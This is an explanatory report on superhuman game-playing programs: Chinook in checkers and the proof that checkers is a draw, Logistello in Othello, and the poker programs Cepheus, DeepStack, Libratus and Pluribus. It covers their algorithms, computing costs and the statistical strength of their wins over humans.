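Tinsley won the match in August 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, but his advantage was smaller than the score suggests. Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine*, a game-by-game account, reports that Chinook led by two wins to one when it stopped responding in game 18. The team forfeited the game, although the position was a draw with correct play. Tinsley took the lead in game 25, after an unfamiliar move order led Chinook out of its opening book. By the last games Chinook needed a win, so Schaeffer changed its settings to complicate play, and it lost game 39.

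Without the forfeit, Tinsley won three games and lost two. Two equal players would split five decisive games three to two more than half the time, so the match doesn't show that Tinsley was stronger. But he missed a win in game 7, and Schaeffer had no doubt that the better player had won.

### The improved program of 1994

The team concluded from the match that raw search was not enough. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) argued that existing techniques alone would not defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. Their experiments also showed that each extra ply of search improved play less than the one before. The team therefore worked on all four parts of the program and got a faster computer.

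| | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8 | 16, each about five times as fast |
| Memory | 256 megabytes | 1 gigabyte |
| Average minimum search depth | 19 plies | about 21 plies |
| Endgame positions | about 40 billion | 148 billion |
| Opening book | | 12 times as large |

(The 1992 database may have been larger. Schaeffer's account of the match suggests about 80 billion positions.)

The computer company Silicon Graphics lent the 1994 machine, which was worth half a million dollars. Computers improved so fast that, nine years later, *Perfection in checkers* (O'Connor, 2003) compared it to a common desktop PC.

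The opening book had been Chinook's greatest weakness. Tournament organizers choose the first three moves at random from 144 sequences, so a player has to know many openings. Opening mistakes had led to three of the four losses in London. Bryant had built a large library of openings for his own program, Colossus, and Schaeffer traded him the six-piece endgame database for it. Chinook spent several months checking the library and corrected hundreds of positions, mostly ones where human analysts had overlooked a draw. The team also found a surprise move in each of eight openings that gave Chinook a good chance of beating Tinsley.

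### What the title proves

The 1994 rematch took place in Boston in August and was supposed to last 30 games. Tinsley withdrew after six draws, the second of which he nearly lost. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995.

Six draws are very weak evidence of which player was better. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games (about 85%) were draws. At that rate, six games would all be draws about 37% of the time, even if one player was somewhat stronger. Chinook won the title under the rules, but it never won a match against Tinsley.

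The evidence from matches against other players is better. Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human, took Tinsley's place in Boston and drew the match, with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook lost one game partly because someone had written "and" instead of "or" in its checkers rules, and it was also running on a slower backup computer. Chinook won a rematch in January 1995 by one game, with 31 draws. Over the two matches, Chinook won only two games to Lafferty's one, which is weak evidence that it was the better player.

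Chinook's longer record is more convincing. It lost seven of 99 tournament and match games in 1992. Schaeffer and Lake later reported one loss in 242 games against the world's strongest players, more than 220 of them against grandmasters. Wins matter too, because avoiding losses is easier in a game with so many draws. Against Ron King, one of the top human players, Chinook had seven wins, no losses and nine draws. If they had been equally strong, Chinook would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven decisive games. The American Checker Federation rated Chinook 80 points above King, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.61.

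By about 1996, Chinook was very probably stronger than any living player. Whether the 1994 version was stronger than Tinsley remains unknown. Either way, a group of about five people had reached the level of the best player in history within five years.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

Schaeffer's group kept working on checkers after Tinsley's death, and in 2007 they proved that neither side can force a win from the starting position. *Checkers Is Solved* has eight authors, all at the University of Alberta.

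The group did not have to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. To prove that Black can avoid losing, they needed only one good move for Black at each turn, as long as it worked against every reply by White. The same argument with the colors reversed shows that White can avoid losing. For example, the group showed that if Black opens with 9-13 (a move from square 9 to square 13), one of White's replies leads to a draw and none of the others is better for White, so 9-13 is a draw. They also had to show that none of Black's six other first moves wins. The proof needed only 19 of about 300 three-move openings.

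The group worked from both ends of the game. It used retrograde analysis to solve all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. To work forward from the start, it used a program that tracked the proof and sent unresolved positions to other computers, where Chinook spent about 15 seconds on each. If Chinook did not find a definite result, a second program searched for a proof for another 100 seconds.

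The managing program first built a rough proof by treating a position as a win whenever Chinook's evaluation gave one side a large enough advantage. It then raised the threshold in steps, extending the proof to cover positions that no longer met it, until only proven wins counted. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million in the game.

The work took 18 years, including a long break. The group finished the eight-piece databases in 1996, after seven years, and stopped because the rest was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, they recomputed those databases in a month. Much of the speedup came from better computers, which the group did not have to develop. The ten-piece databases were ready in 2005. During the last year, the forward search ran on an average of 50 computers.

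The proof depends on a very long computation, so a programming or data error could have affected it. The group checked all the results for consistency, and others independently verified some of them. A program that follows the proof would never lose to a player like Tinsley, but it might not beat him either, since the proof does not always show how to punish a mistake.

### Othello and Scrabble

One person can do most of the work on such a program, as Michael Buro did on Logistello, which plays Othello. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Buro began the program as doctoral work at the University of Paderborn in Germany, according to Jay Scott's *Logistello*, and improved it at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. Like TD-Gammon and unlike Chinook, Logistello got its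 evaluation function largely from data, by estimating the values of board patterns from training positions.

In August 1997 Logistello beat the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer 1997) reports that Logistello ran on a single 233-megahertz Pentium Pro, an ordinary PC processor, and won the first three games 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. An equal opponent would win six games in a row only once in 64 times. Logistello also won all 22 of its games in a computer tournament that year, according to its *Tournament Results* page.

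Three months before the Othello match, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Buro's *Frequently asked questions about the match* compares the two events. The chess players competed for $1.1 million and the Othello players for $4,000. Kasparov had almost no information about Deep Blue, but Murakami could study hundreds of Logistello's games and a full description of its methods, so Logistello is less likely to have won through surprise.

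Murakami's match was the first multi-game match between an Othello world champion and a strong program. Programs may therefore have passed the best humans some years earlier, and the date of the match doesn't show how quickly they did so.

Brian Sheppard's Maven did the same for Scrabble, in which players form words from letters they draw at random and hide from each other. *Checkers Is Solved* lists Maven, Chinook and Logistello as superhuman programs. A short match would settle little in Scrabble, as in backgammon, because of the luck in drawing letters.

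## Two-player poker from university groups: DeepStack and Libratus

In the winter of 2016–17, two computer programs built by university groups beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, played in November and December. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus played in January. DeepStack had ten authors and Libratus had two, but each project needed more than a million core-hours of computing.

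In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer turns up three shared cards after the first round of betting, a fourth after the second and a fifth after the third, and then there is a final round of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. In the limit version the rules set the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

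Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a bet one player must make before the deal, while the other must bet half as much. The players alternate between these bets, so someone who folds every hand loses (1,000 + 500)/2 = 750 mbb on average. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable win rate.

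### Why poker defeats ordinary tree search

A chess program can evaluate a position without knowing how the players reached it. Kuhn poker, a tiny game researchers use as an example, shows why this doesn't work when cards are hidden. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Either player can bet one more chip, and the other must then call or fold. If neither folds, the higher card wins.

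Suppose a player holds the 2 and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the opponent has the 1 and loses two if the opponent has the 3. An opponent who bets with every 3 and never bluffs wins two chips from every call. If the opponent also bets with every 1, calling breaks even on average. If the opponent bluffs with a third of the 1s, three out of four bets come from a 3, and calling is worth (3/4)(−2) + (1/4)(2) = −1 chip, the same as folding.

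The value of calling therefore depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which nobody can see from the table. An evaluation function like Chinook's, which gives each position one number, cannot express this. A program also cannot work out the best play for this situation separately from the rest of the game, because how often the opponent bluffs depends in turn on how often the player calls, and the player can interpret a bet only by considering what the opponent would have done with a different card.

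### How regret produces a strategy

Counterfactual regret minimization deals with this by working out both players' strategies together through self-play. It builds on a simple rule called regret matching. After each round, a player calculates the regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than what the player actually did. The player adds up these regrets over all rounds and chooses the next action with probability

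p(a) = R⁺(a) / (the sum of R⁺ over all actions)

R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero if the total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the player picks at random.

Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, and the table adds a third. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In round 1, the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more.

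| Round | Player | Opponent | New regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regret | Probabilities for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The probabilities happen to reach the equilibrium after round 3, but they will swing away again after the next round, whatever its result. The average of the strategies used in all the rounds does settle down, provided both players follow the rule. After three rounds, that average is still 17% rock, 39% paper and 44% scissors. Neller and Lanctot say people often misunderstand this and expect the final strategy to be the answer.

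In a 2007 paper from the University of Alberta, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the rule to games with many decisions. The program keeps separate regret totals for every information set, meaning everything a player can see when making a decision: the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. After each round of self-play, it adds this amount to the total for each action:

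(chance that the deal and the opponent's play lead to this decision) × (value of taking the action − value of the current strategy)

In Kuhn poker, suppose the opponent bets with every 3 and bluffs with half of the 1s, and the player holding the 2 calls half the time. Calling is worth −2/3 of a chip and folding is worth −1, so the current strategy is worth −5/6. The player gets the 2 in a third of deals and then faces a bet three-quarters of the time, so the first factor is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The total for calling rises by 1/4 × (−2/3 + 5/6) = 1/24, and the total for folding falls by the same amount. The player will now call more often, which makes bluffing less profitable, and the opponent's own regrets then lead it to bluff less.

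Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this process approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. After T rounds, the average regret is at most a constant divided by √T, so four times as many rounds halve the limit. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy.

### Grouping similar hands and bets

Even limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, far too many for a computer of 2007. Researchers therefore used abstraction: they solved a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands by strength into ten groups in the first betting round, and split each group into ten more in every later round. That left 57 million information sets, and four processors solved the smaller game in under 14 days, or about 1,300 processor-hours.

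In no-limit poker, programs also have to group bet sizes. A program might consider only multiples of $100 and treat a bet of $101 as $100. That is harmless, but a bet of $150 calls for a different response than a bet of $100 or $200 does, and an opponent can choose such amounts on purpose.

Moravčík and colleagues showed how much programs could lose through these gaps. Their technique, local best response, uses a program's probabilities to look for profitable replies. It won at least 3,300 mbb from each of three leading programs of 2014 and 2016, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Humans did not find such large gaps, but they still had the advantage. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, by 91 mbb.

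### Cepheus and the limit game

An Alberta team solved the full limit game without grouping any hands. Professor Michael Bowling, his doctoral students Neil Burch and Michael Johanson, and the Finnish software developer Oskari Tammelin created the program, Cepheus, according to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold 'em* (2015).

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes two improvements, both from Tammelin. One was compression, which reduced the storage needed from 262 terabytes to under 11. The other was CFR+, a version of the algorithm in which total regret never drops below zero. In the original method, if an action's total falls to −100, the program doesn't try it again until the total has risen by the full 100. In CFR+ the total stays at 0, so the program tries the action again as soon as it looks useful.

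The group ran CFR+ for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 cores each, or about 7.9 million core-hours, and went through the entire game 1,579 times. The resulting strategy loses at most 0.986 mbb per hand on average, even to a perfect opponent who knows exactly how it plays.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a person could not reliably detect so small a flaw in a lifetime of play. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand in limit poker has a standard deviation of around 5,000 mbb, so the standard error of the average would be 5,000/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 mbb. After 70 years of perfect play, the opponent would expect to be ahead by only about one and a half standard errors.

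This is better evidence than any match because it covers all possible opponents. It also showed that a program can do well in matches and still have large weaknesses that nobody has found. The group's own 2009 program lost to Cepheus by only 19 mbb, but a perfect opponent would have beaten it by 441 mbb.

### Solving part of the game again during play

The same approach can't work for no-limit hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. DeepStack and Libratus instead did much of their computation during the game, working out a more detailed strategy for the situation that had come up. Researchers call the rest of the game from that point a subgame.

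A program can be exploited if it solves a subgame by assuming that the opponent has played as its original strategy predicts, because its estimate of the opponent's likely hands may be wrong if the opponent has played differently. Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a safer method in 2014. For each hand that the opponent might have, the program calculates what that hand was worth to the opponent under the original strategy. It then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent can either take that amount and stop or play on. If a pair of aces was worth 2 chips and the new strategy lets the opponent win 3 with it, the opponent will play on, and the program has to change the new strategy. The final strategy leaves the opponent no better off with any hand than under the original, apart from errors in the estimates.

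In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) tested the methods on three simplified games small enough to solve exactly. The table shows how much each strategy would lose to a perfect opponent, in thousandths of a big blind (mbb).

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strategy only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
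| Subgame solving with an assumed opponent | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Across three games, assuming how the opponent had played gave the best result in one but made the strategy almost ten times worse in another. The safe method improved the strategy in all three.

### How DeepStack works

DeepStack solves the current situation again whenever it has to act, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only two lists. One gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives a limit on how much the opponent can expect to win with each hand.

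DeepStack updates the first list after each of its own actions. Suppose two hands are equally likely, and its strategy raises 80% of the time with one and 20% of the time with the other. After a raise, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Neither list changes when the opponent acts, so DeepStack never has to round the opponent's bet to an amount it has already studied.

The lists are short because a player can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that such methods need more computation as the number of possibilities grows. Later programs for games with far more hidden information needed a different approach.

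Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack stops at the end of the betting round and uses a neural network as its evaluation function. The network takes the pot size, the shared cards and the probability of every hand for both players, and outputs a value for every hand instead of a single number, which avoids the problem in the Kuhn poker example. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes for itself. These shortcuts reduce each problem to about ten million decision points, which a single gaming graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that continual re-solving approaches an equilibrium if the network is accurate enough, but the proof doesn't apply when DeepStack ignores most bet sizes.

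DeepStack did not learn from any human games, and most of its computing went into producing training data. The team generated ten million random situations with four shared cards, giving each player random probabilities of holding each hand. Solving them on a research cluster in Quebec took over 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours. The team trained a network on the results, then used it to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, which took half a year of graphics-processor time. Training the networks took about two days on one graphics processor.

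### DeepStack's matches and its opponents

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. They played 44,852 hands in total, and 11 completed the 3,000 hands the team asked for. DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb (95% confidence interval).

The team narrowed this range with AIVAT, a method for removing some of the luck. If a card raises DeepStack's expected winnings from one big blind to four, AIVAT subtracts the extra three from the result. It also corrects for DeepStack's own random choices. The corrections average out to zero, so they don't favor either side. The adjusted win rate was 486 ± 40 mbb. Reaching the same precision without AIVAT would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

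The correction mattered most for individual players. Martin Sturc, who did best of those who finished, won 515 mbb from DeepStack before it was applied. After the correction, DeepStack led him by 70 ± 119 mbb, which is too close to show who was better. DeepStack beat each of the other ten players who finished by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack was almost certainly better than this group, but these players were probably not among the best at the two-player game. The team accepted people who described themselves as professional poker players, and Brown and Sandholm, whose program was a rival, noted that the players did not specialize in two-player no-limit. Two of those who finished lost about 1,000 mbb a hand, more than if they had folded every hand. Most players also had weak incentives. Only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so a player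 who fell behind had little reason to play carefully.

DeepStack beat the three best finishers by 70, 126 and 139 mbb, well below its average margin. These figures may slightly understate its advantage, since top finishers tend to have had some luck that AIVAT didn't remove. Local best response also found no weakness, losing at least 350 mbb to DeepStack in every setting. That is good evidence that DeepStack had fixed the worst problems of earlier programs, although a more thorough search might still find others.

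### How Libratus works

Libratus did most of its computation before the match. It used a version of counterfactual regret minimization to compute a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. The algorithm sampled possible hands instead of going through them all. It also usually skipped unpromising actions, which made it about three times as fast. The blueprint treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds, but for the last round it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

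When the third betting round begins, Libratus stops playing from the blueprint and solves the subgame in detail, without grouping any hands. It uses the blueprint only to estimate what each of the opponent's hands should be worth. If the opponent then bets an amount the solution doesn't include, Libratus solves the rest of the game again with that exact bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In a small test game, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets would have lost 1,465 mbb to a perfect opponent, and one that used safe nested solving would have lost 119.

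Unlike DeepStack, Libratus always solved a subgame to the end of the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that this was too slow for the first half of a hand, so Libratus had to look up its early moves in the blueprint and round the opponent's bets. The professionals could look for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, a third part of the program chose up to three of the sizes they had used most in the first round, favoring those furthest from any in the blueprint. It computed responses to them and normally added these by morning. This closed gaps in Libratus's own strategy, and mostly did not try to exploit the humans' habits.

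Nested solving seems to have made more difference than the blueprint. Using only the blueprint, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's 2016 champion program, by 8 ± 15 mbb, which is close to even. With nested solving, it won by 63 ± 28 mbb. But nested solving depends on estimates from the blueprint, so these results don't show that Libratus could have succeeded with a blueprint that took much less computation.

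### Libratus's match

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. It won by 147 mbb overall and beat each of them individually. The players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the weakest of the four, so most of them had a reason to play well throughout.

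Brown and Sandholm's article does not give a luck-adjusted win rate like DeepStack's, but the match was nearly three times as long as all of DeepStack's matches together. They calculated a P value of 0.0002, so a result this extreme would be very unlikely between equal players. That value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb and a range of roughly 70 to 225 mbb for Libratus's true advantage. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right, because both sides changed their play during the match.

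DeepStack's larger margin doesn't mean that it was stronger than Libratus, since weaker opponents lose more. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, told Scientific American in *Time to Fold, Humans* that it was unclear which program was better, because Libratus had faced more elite players and DeepStack had won by more. There is better evidence that Libratus was superhuman, since it beat four top specialists who had money at stake and nearly three weeks to find its weaknesses. DeepStack's matches show only that it could beat professionals of mixed ability.

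### Small teams with large computers

All of these programs required a lot of computation. The last column shows how long a single 64-core server would have needed for the core-hours alone.

| Program | Authors | Computing before play | Time on a 64-core server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 4 | 7.9 million core-hours | 14 years |
| DeepStack | 10 | 1.5 million core-hours, plus about 4,400 GPU-hours | 2.7 years |
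| Libratus | 2 | about 15 million core-hours | 27 years |

Libratus ran on Bridges, the publicly funded supercomputer that Pluribus later used. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, the 15 million core-hours took two months, equivalent to about 10,000 cores running continuously. Libratus needed about 1,400 cores during the match, whereas DeepStack played on one graphics card. Facebook's estimate for Pluribus implies a price of about 1.2 cents per core-hour. At that rate, Libratus's computing would have cost about $180,000. A company could easily have paid that, but few pairs of researchers could have without a public grant of computer time.

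Libratus and DeepStack are therefore good evidence that a large team isn't necessary, but poor evidence that little computing is enough. They are also stronger evidence than TD-Gammon or Chinook against the idea that big jumps come in neglected fields. Bowling and colleagues report that dozens of research groups and hobbyists worked on limit hold'em after an annual competition for poker programs began in 2006. Most of these groups were presumably small, so total spending may still have been low compared with DeepMind's on Go.

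Both teams drew heavily on earlier work from this community. Libratus solved its subgames with Tammelin's CFR+ and built on safe solving methods from Alberta and Prague. Brown and Sandholm chose most of its bet sizes by studying the best programs in the competition. Sandholm's group had been working on poker for well over a decade.

Progress in limit hold'em was fairly steady during these years, with the 2009 program an exception. A perfect opponent would have won 298 mbb from Alberta's 2007 competition program, 135 from the 2010 version, 37 from the group's best program of 2012 and less than 1 from Cepheus. Progress in no-limit looks more like a jump, from Claudico's loss in 2015 to Libratus's clear win in January 2017. But the size of the jump is uncertain, because Claudico's match lasted 80,000 hands, which Moravčík and colleagues note may be too few to separate players of quite different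 skill.

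## Six-player poker trained for about $150: Pluribus

Two and a half years after Libratus's match, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Brown and Sandholm designed the algorithms, and Brown wrote the code. Eleven other people played against early versions, and a twelfth built the display.

Facebook employed one of the two researchers, Brown, who had joined its AI laboratory in 2018 while finishing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. It also paid the professionals who played in the experiments. But the computing came from the publicly funded center in Pittsburgh, and federal research grants supported the university's work.

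### What changes with more than two players

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average holds only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, one player's mistake can hurt a second player and benefit a third.

Even if every player follows an equilibrium strategy, the result may also fail to be an equilibrium because they chose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. If three players choose hours on a clock face, they are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8, but also at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If one player takes 12 from the first set, another takes 5 from the second and the third takes 10 from the last, two of them end up only two hours apart.

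Equilibria are also very hard to compute for more than two players. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried to beat professionals in practice rather than find an equilibrium. Their regret-minimization algorithm still has some guarantees with six players, such as learning to avoid any action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponents do. But it could still lose to good players.

Poker itself probably made Pluribus's task easier. Most players fold early, so many hands become two-player contests after the first betting round. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on a bluffing game in which everyone stays in to the end, argues that it is therefore unclear how well poker programs handle hands with many active players. Poker players also have few chances to cooperate, and Facebook AI acknowledges that self-play fails in some very simple games that require coordination.

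### Cheaper self-play

Like Libratus, Pluribus started with a blueprint that it learned through self-play. Cepheus had gone through every possible hand and betting sequence in each round of training. Pluribus took samples instead:

1. It chose one player to update and played out a hand using every player's current strategy.
2. It went back to each of that player's decisions and played out the other possible actions too.
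3. It added the difference between each action's result and the strategy's average result to the regret for that action.
4. It did the same for the next player.

If six players each act once with three choices, there are 3⁶ = 729 betting sequences. A sampled pass follows only three of them, one for each choice of the player being updated. This makes the estimate noisier, so the program needs many more passes. Libratus also used sampling, so sampling doesn't explain why Pluribus was so much cheaper.

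Pluribus also gave less weight to the start of training, when its play was nearly random. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) illustrates the problem with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The program first tries each a third of the time, for an average of about −333,333. Both harmless actions then have a regret of about 333,333, so the difference of 1 between them hardly matters. CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus, needs 471,407 rounds before it always chooses the best action.

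Their alternative, Linear CFR, multiplies the regrets from round t by t. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100. Linear CFR needs only 970 rounds to solve the same problem. Pluribus used a version of it for the first 400 minutes of training, after which the extra multiplications were no longer worth the time.

After 200 minutes, Pluribus also began to skip actions with very negative regret in 95% of its passes, checking them in the other 5% in case they had become useful. It never skipped actions that ended the hand immediately, since checking those took little computation. It also never skipped actions in the last betting round. In earlier rounds, skipping not only saves computation but also lets the strategy shared by a group of similar hands fit the hands that good play reaches. Skipping in the last round doesn't have this second benefit.

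### Searching only a few moves ahead

Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round. In later rounds it searched for a better strategy during play. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, but each additional player makes that search much larger. If more than two players reached the second round, Pluribus looked ahead only to the start of the third round or to the second raise, whichever came first.

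The difficulty is what to assume about play beyond that point. Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos had proposed a solution for two-player games in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*: let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. Suppose that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and that the opponent can respond by always playing any one of them. The player's average results are:

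- p − 2s against rock
- 2s − r against paper
- 2r − 2p against scissors

The player avoids losing to any of the three only if r = p = 2s, so the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. As in the ordinary game, a search that assumed a fixed equilibrium opponent could not find this equilibrium.

Pluribus used four continuation strategies. One was the blueprint, and the other three were versions of it that favored folding, calling or raising. To make each version, Brown and Sandholm multiplied the probability of the favored action by five and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% (*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that favors folding has weights of 100, 50 and 30, so it folds about 56% of the time. Every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses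 among the four strategies. In the earlier two-player program, only the opponent could choose, which made the program too cautious.

Pluribus estimated its opponents' cards by assuming they had played as it would have. This risky kind of subgame solving had made one of Brown and Sandholm's test strategies almost ten times worse, but they used it because it usually plays better in practice and was about four times as fast in six-player poker. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always searched from the start of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents having played differently since then.

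### Checking the bill

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server. Exactly eight days on 64 cores is 12,288 core-hours, which agrees with the published 12,400 if the run took about two hours longer.

The $144 estimate is based on the price of "spot instances", spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount and can take back at short notice. (Facebook AI says its figure of under $150 is based on "typical" rates.) The spot price works out to 1.16 cents per core-hour. At that rate, Libratus's computing would cost about $174,000 rather than the $180,000 that the rounded rate gave. Playing 10,000 hands with Pluribus controlling all six players would cost around $18, since it ran on 28 cores and took about 20 seconds per hand.

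A press report, Kahn (2019), *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, instead gives 128,400 core-hours, which would have taken the server 84 days. The figure is probably a typing error, since Kahn also gives the cost as less than $150.

The $144 covers only the final run of the blueprint computation. It doesn't include the years of research behind Pluribus or the help of Darren Elias, a professional poker player. Elias played against test versions and pointed out their mistakes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

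### Where the savings came from

Brown and Sandholm did not test each improvement separately against humans because that would have been too expensive. They estimated that searching only a few moves ahead cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. They thought discounting made training about three times as fast and the new way of skipping actions doubled its speed.

The factor of 100,000 compares Pluribus with a six-player program that uses the older kind of search, so it can't by itself explain why Pluribus needed 1,200 times fewer core-hours than Libratus, which played a smaller game. If the other two estimates are right, faster training accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of about 200 most likely comes from a much less detailed blueprint. Libratus sorted the possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups, while Pluribus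 used 200 groups. This calculation is rough because six players also produce many more betting sequences.

A less detailed blueprint normally means weaker play. The best evidence that search can make up for this comes from Modicum, the two-player program in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, and the program could play on a four-core processor. The table shows its results against two earlier programs, in mbb per hand with 95% confidence intervals.

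| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Baby Tartanian8 had used about two million core-hours, nearly 3,000 times as many as Modicum, but it did not search during play. Search made up for this difference in training. Even a basic search gave Modicum most of the improvement, but it beat Baby Tartanian8 only when its search allowed the opponent to choose among several strategies. For Pluribus, the direct saving probably came mostly from the simpler blueprint, which was good enough because the search was better.

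### The two experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals at a time played against a single copy for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The 13 participants had each won at least $1 million at poker. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand from a $50,000 prize pool, depending on how well they did. In the other, one professional played against five copies, which had no information about which player was human and could not collude.

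| Format | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13, in rotation | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| One human, five copies | Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| One human, five copies | Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| One human, five copies | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

All these figures include AIVAT, the correction for luck that DeepStack's team also used. If Pluribus had no advantage, it would have done this well against the group of 13 about 2.8% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence. A test that also allowed for Pluribus being worse than the humans would give 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. (Facebook AI reports 2.1%, apparently because it included 13 hands that the paper left out.) But Pluribus also won in the other format, and without an advantage, the combined results would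 occur only about once in 500 times.

Loeliger's result matters most for deciding whether Pluribus was superhuman. Facebook AI added it after Brown and Sandholm had submitted their paper, and said that many people considered Loeliger the best player in the world at this form of poker. Loeliger lost to Pluribus by only half a standard error, so either could have been the better player. Pluribus was very probably better than elite professionals on average, but the experiments don't show that it was better than the best one.

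### A win with a losing score

Pluribus lost about 700 big blinds to the 13 professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives its uncorrected result as −70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88.

In *Playing the Player*, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call the claimed win contentious for this reason. They say that AIVAT measures how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of its own strategy, not how much it won. But *AIVAT* (2016) proves that the corrections average out to zero even if the estimates behind them are poor, so the corrected score is a fair estimate of what Pluribus would win in the long run. By this estimate, bad luck lowered its actual result by 118 mbb per hand. That is about 1.4 times the typical effect of luck over 10,000 hands, which is not very surprising.

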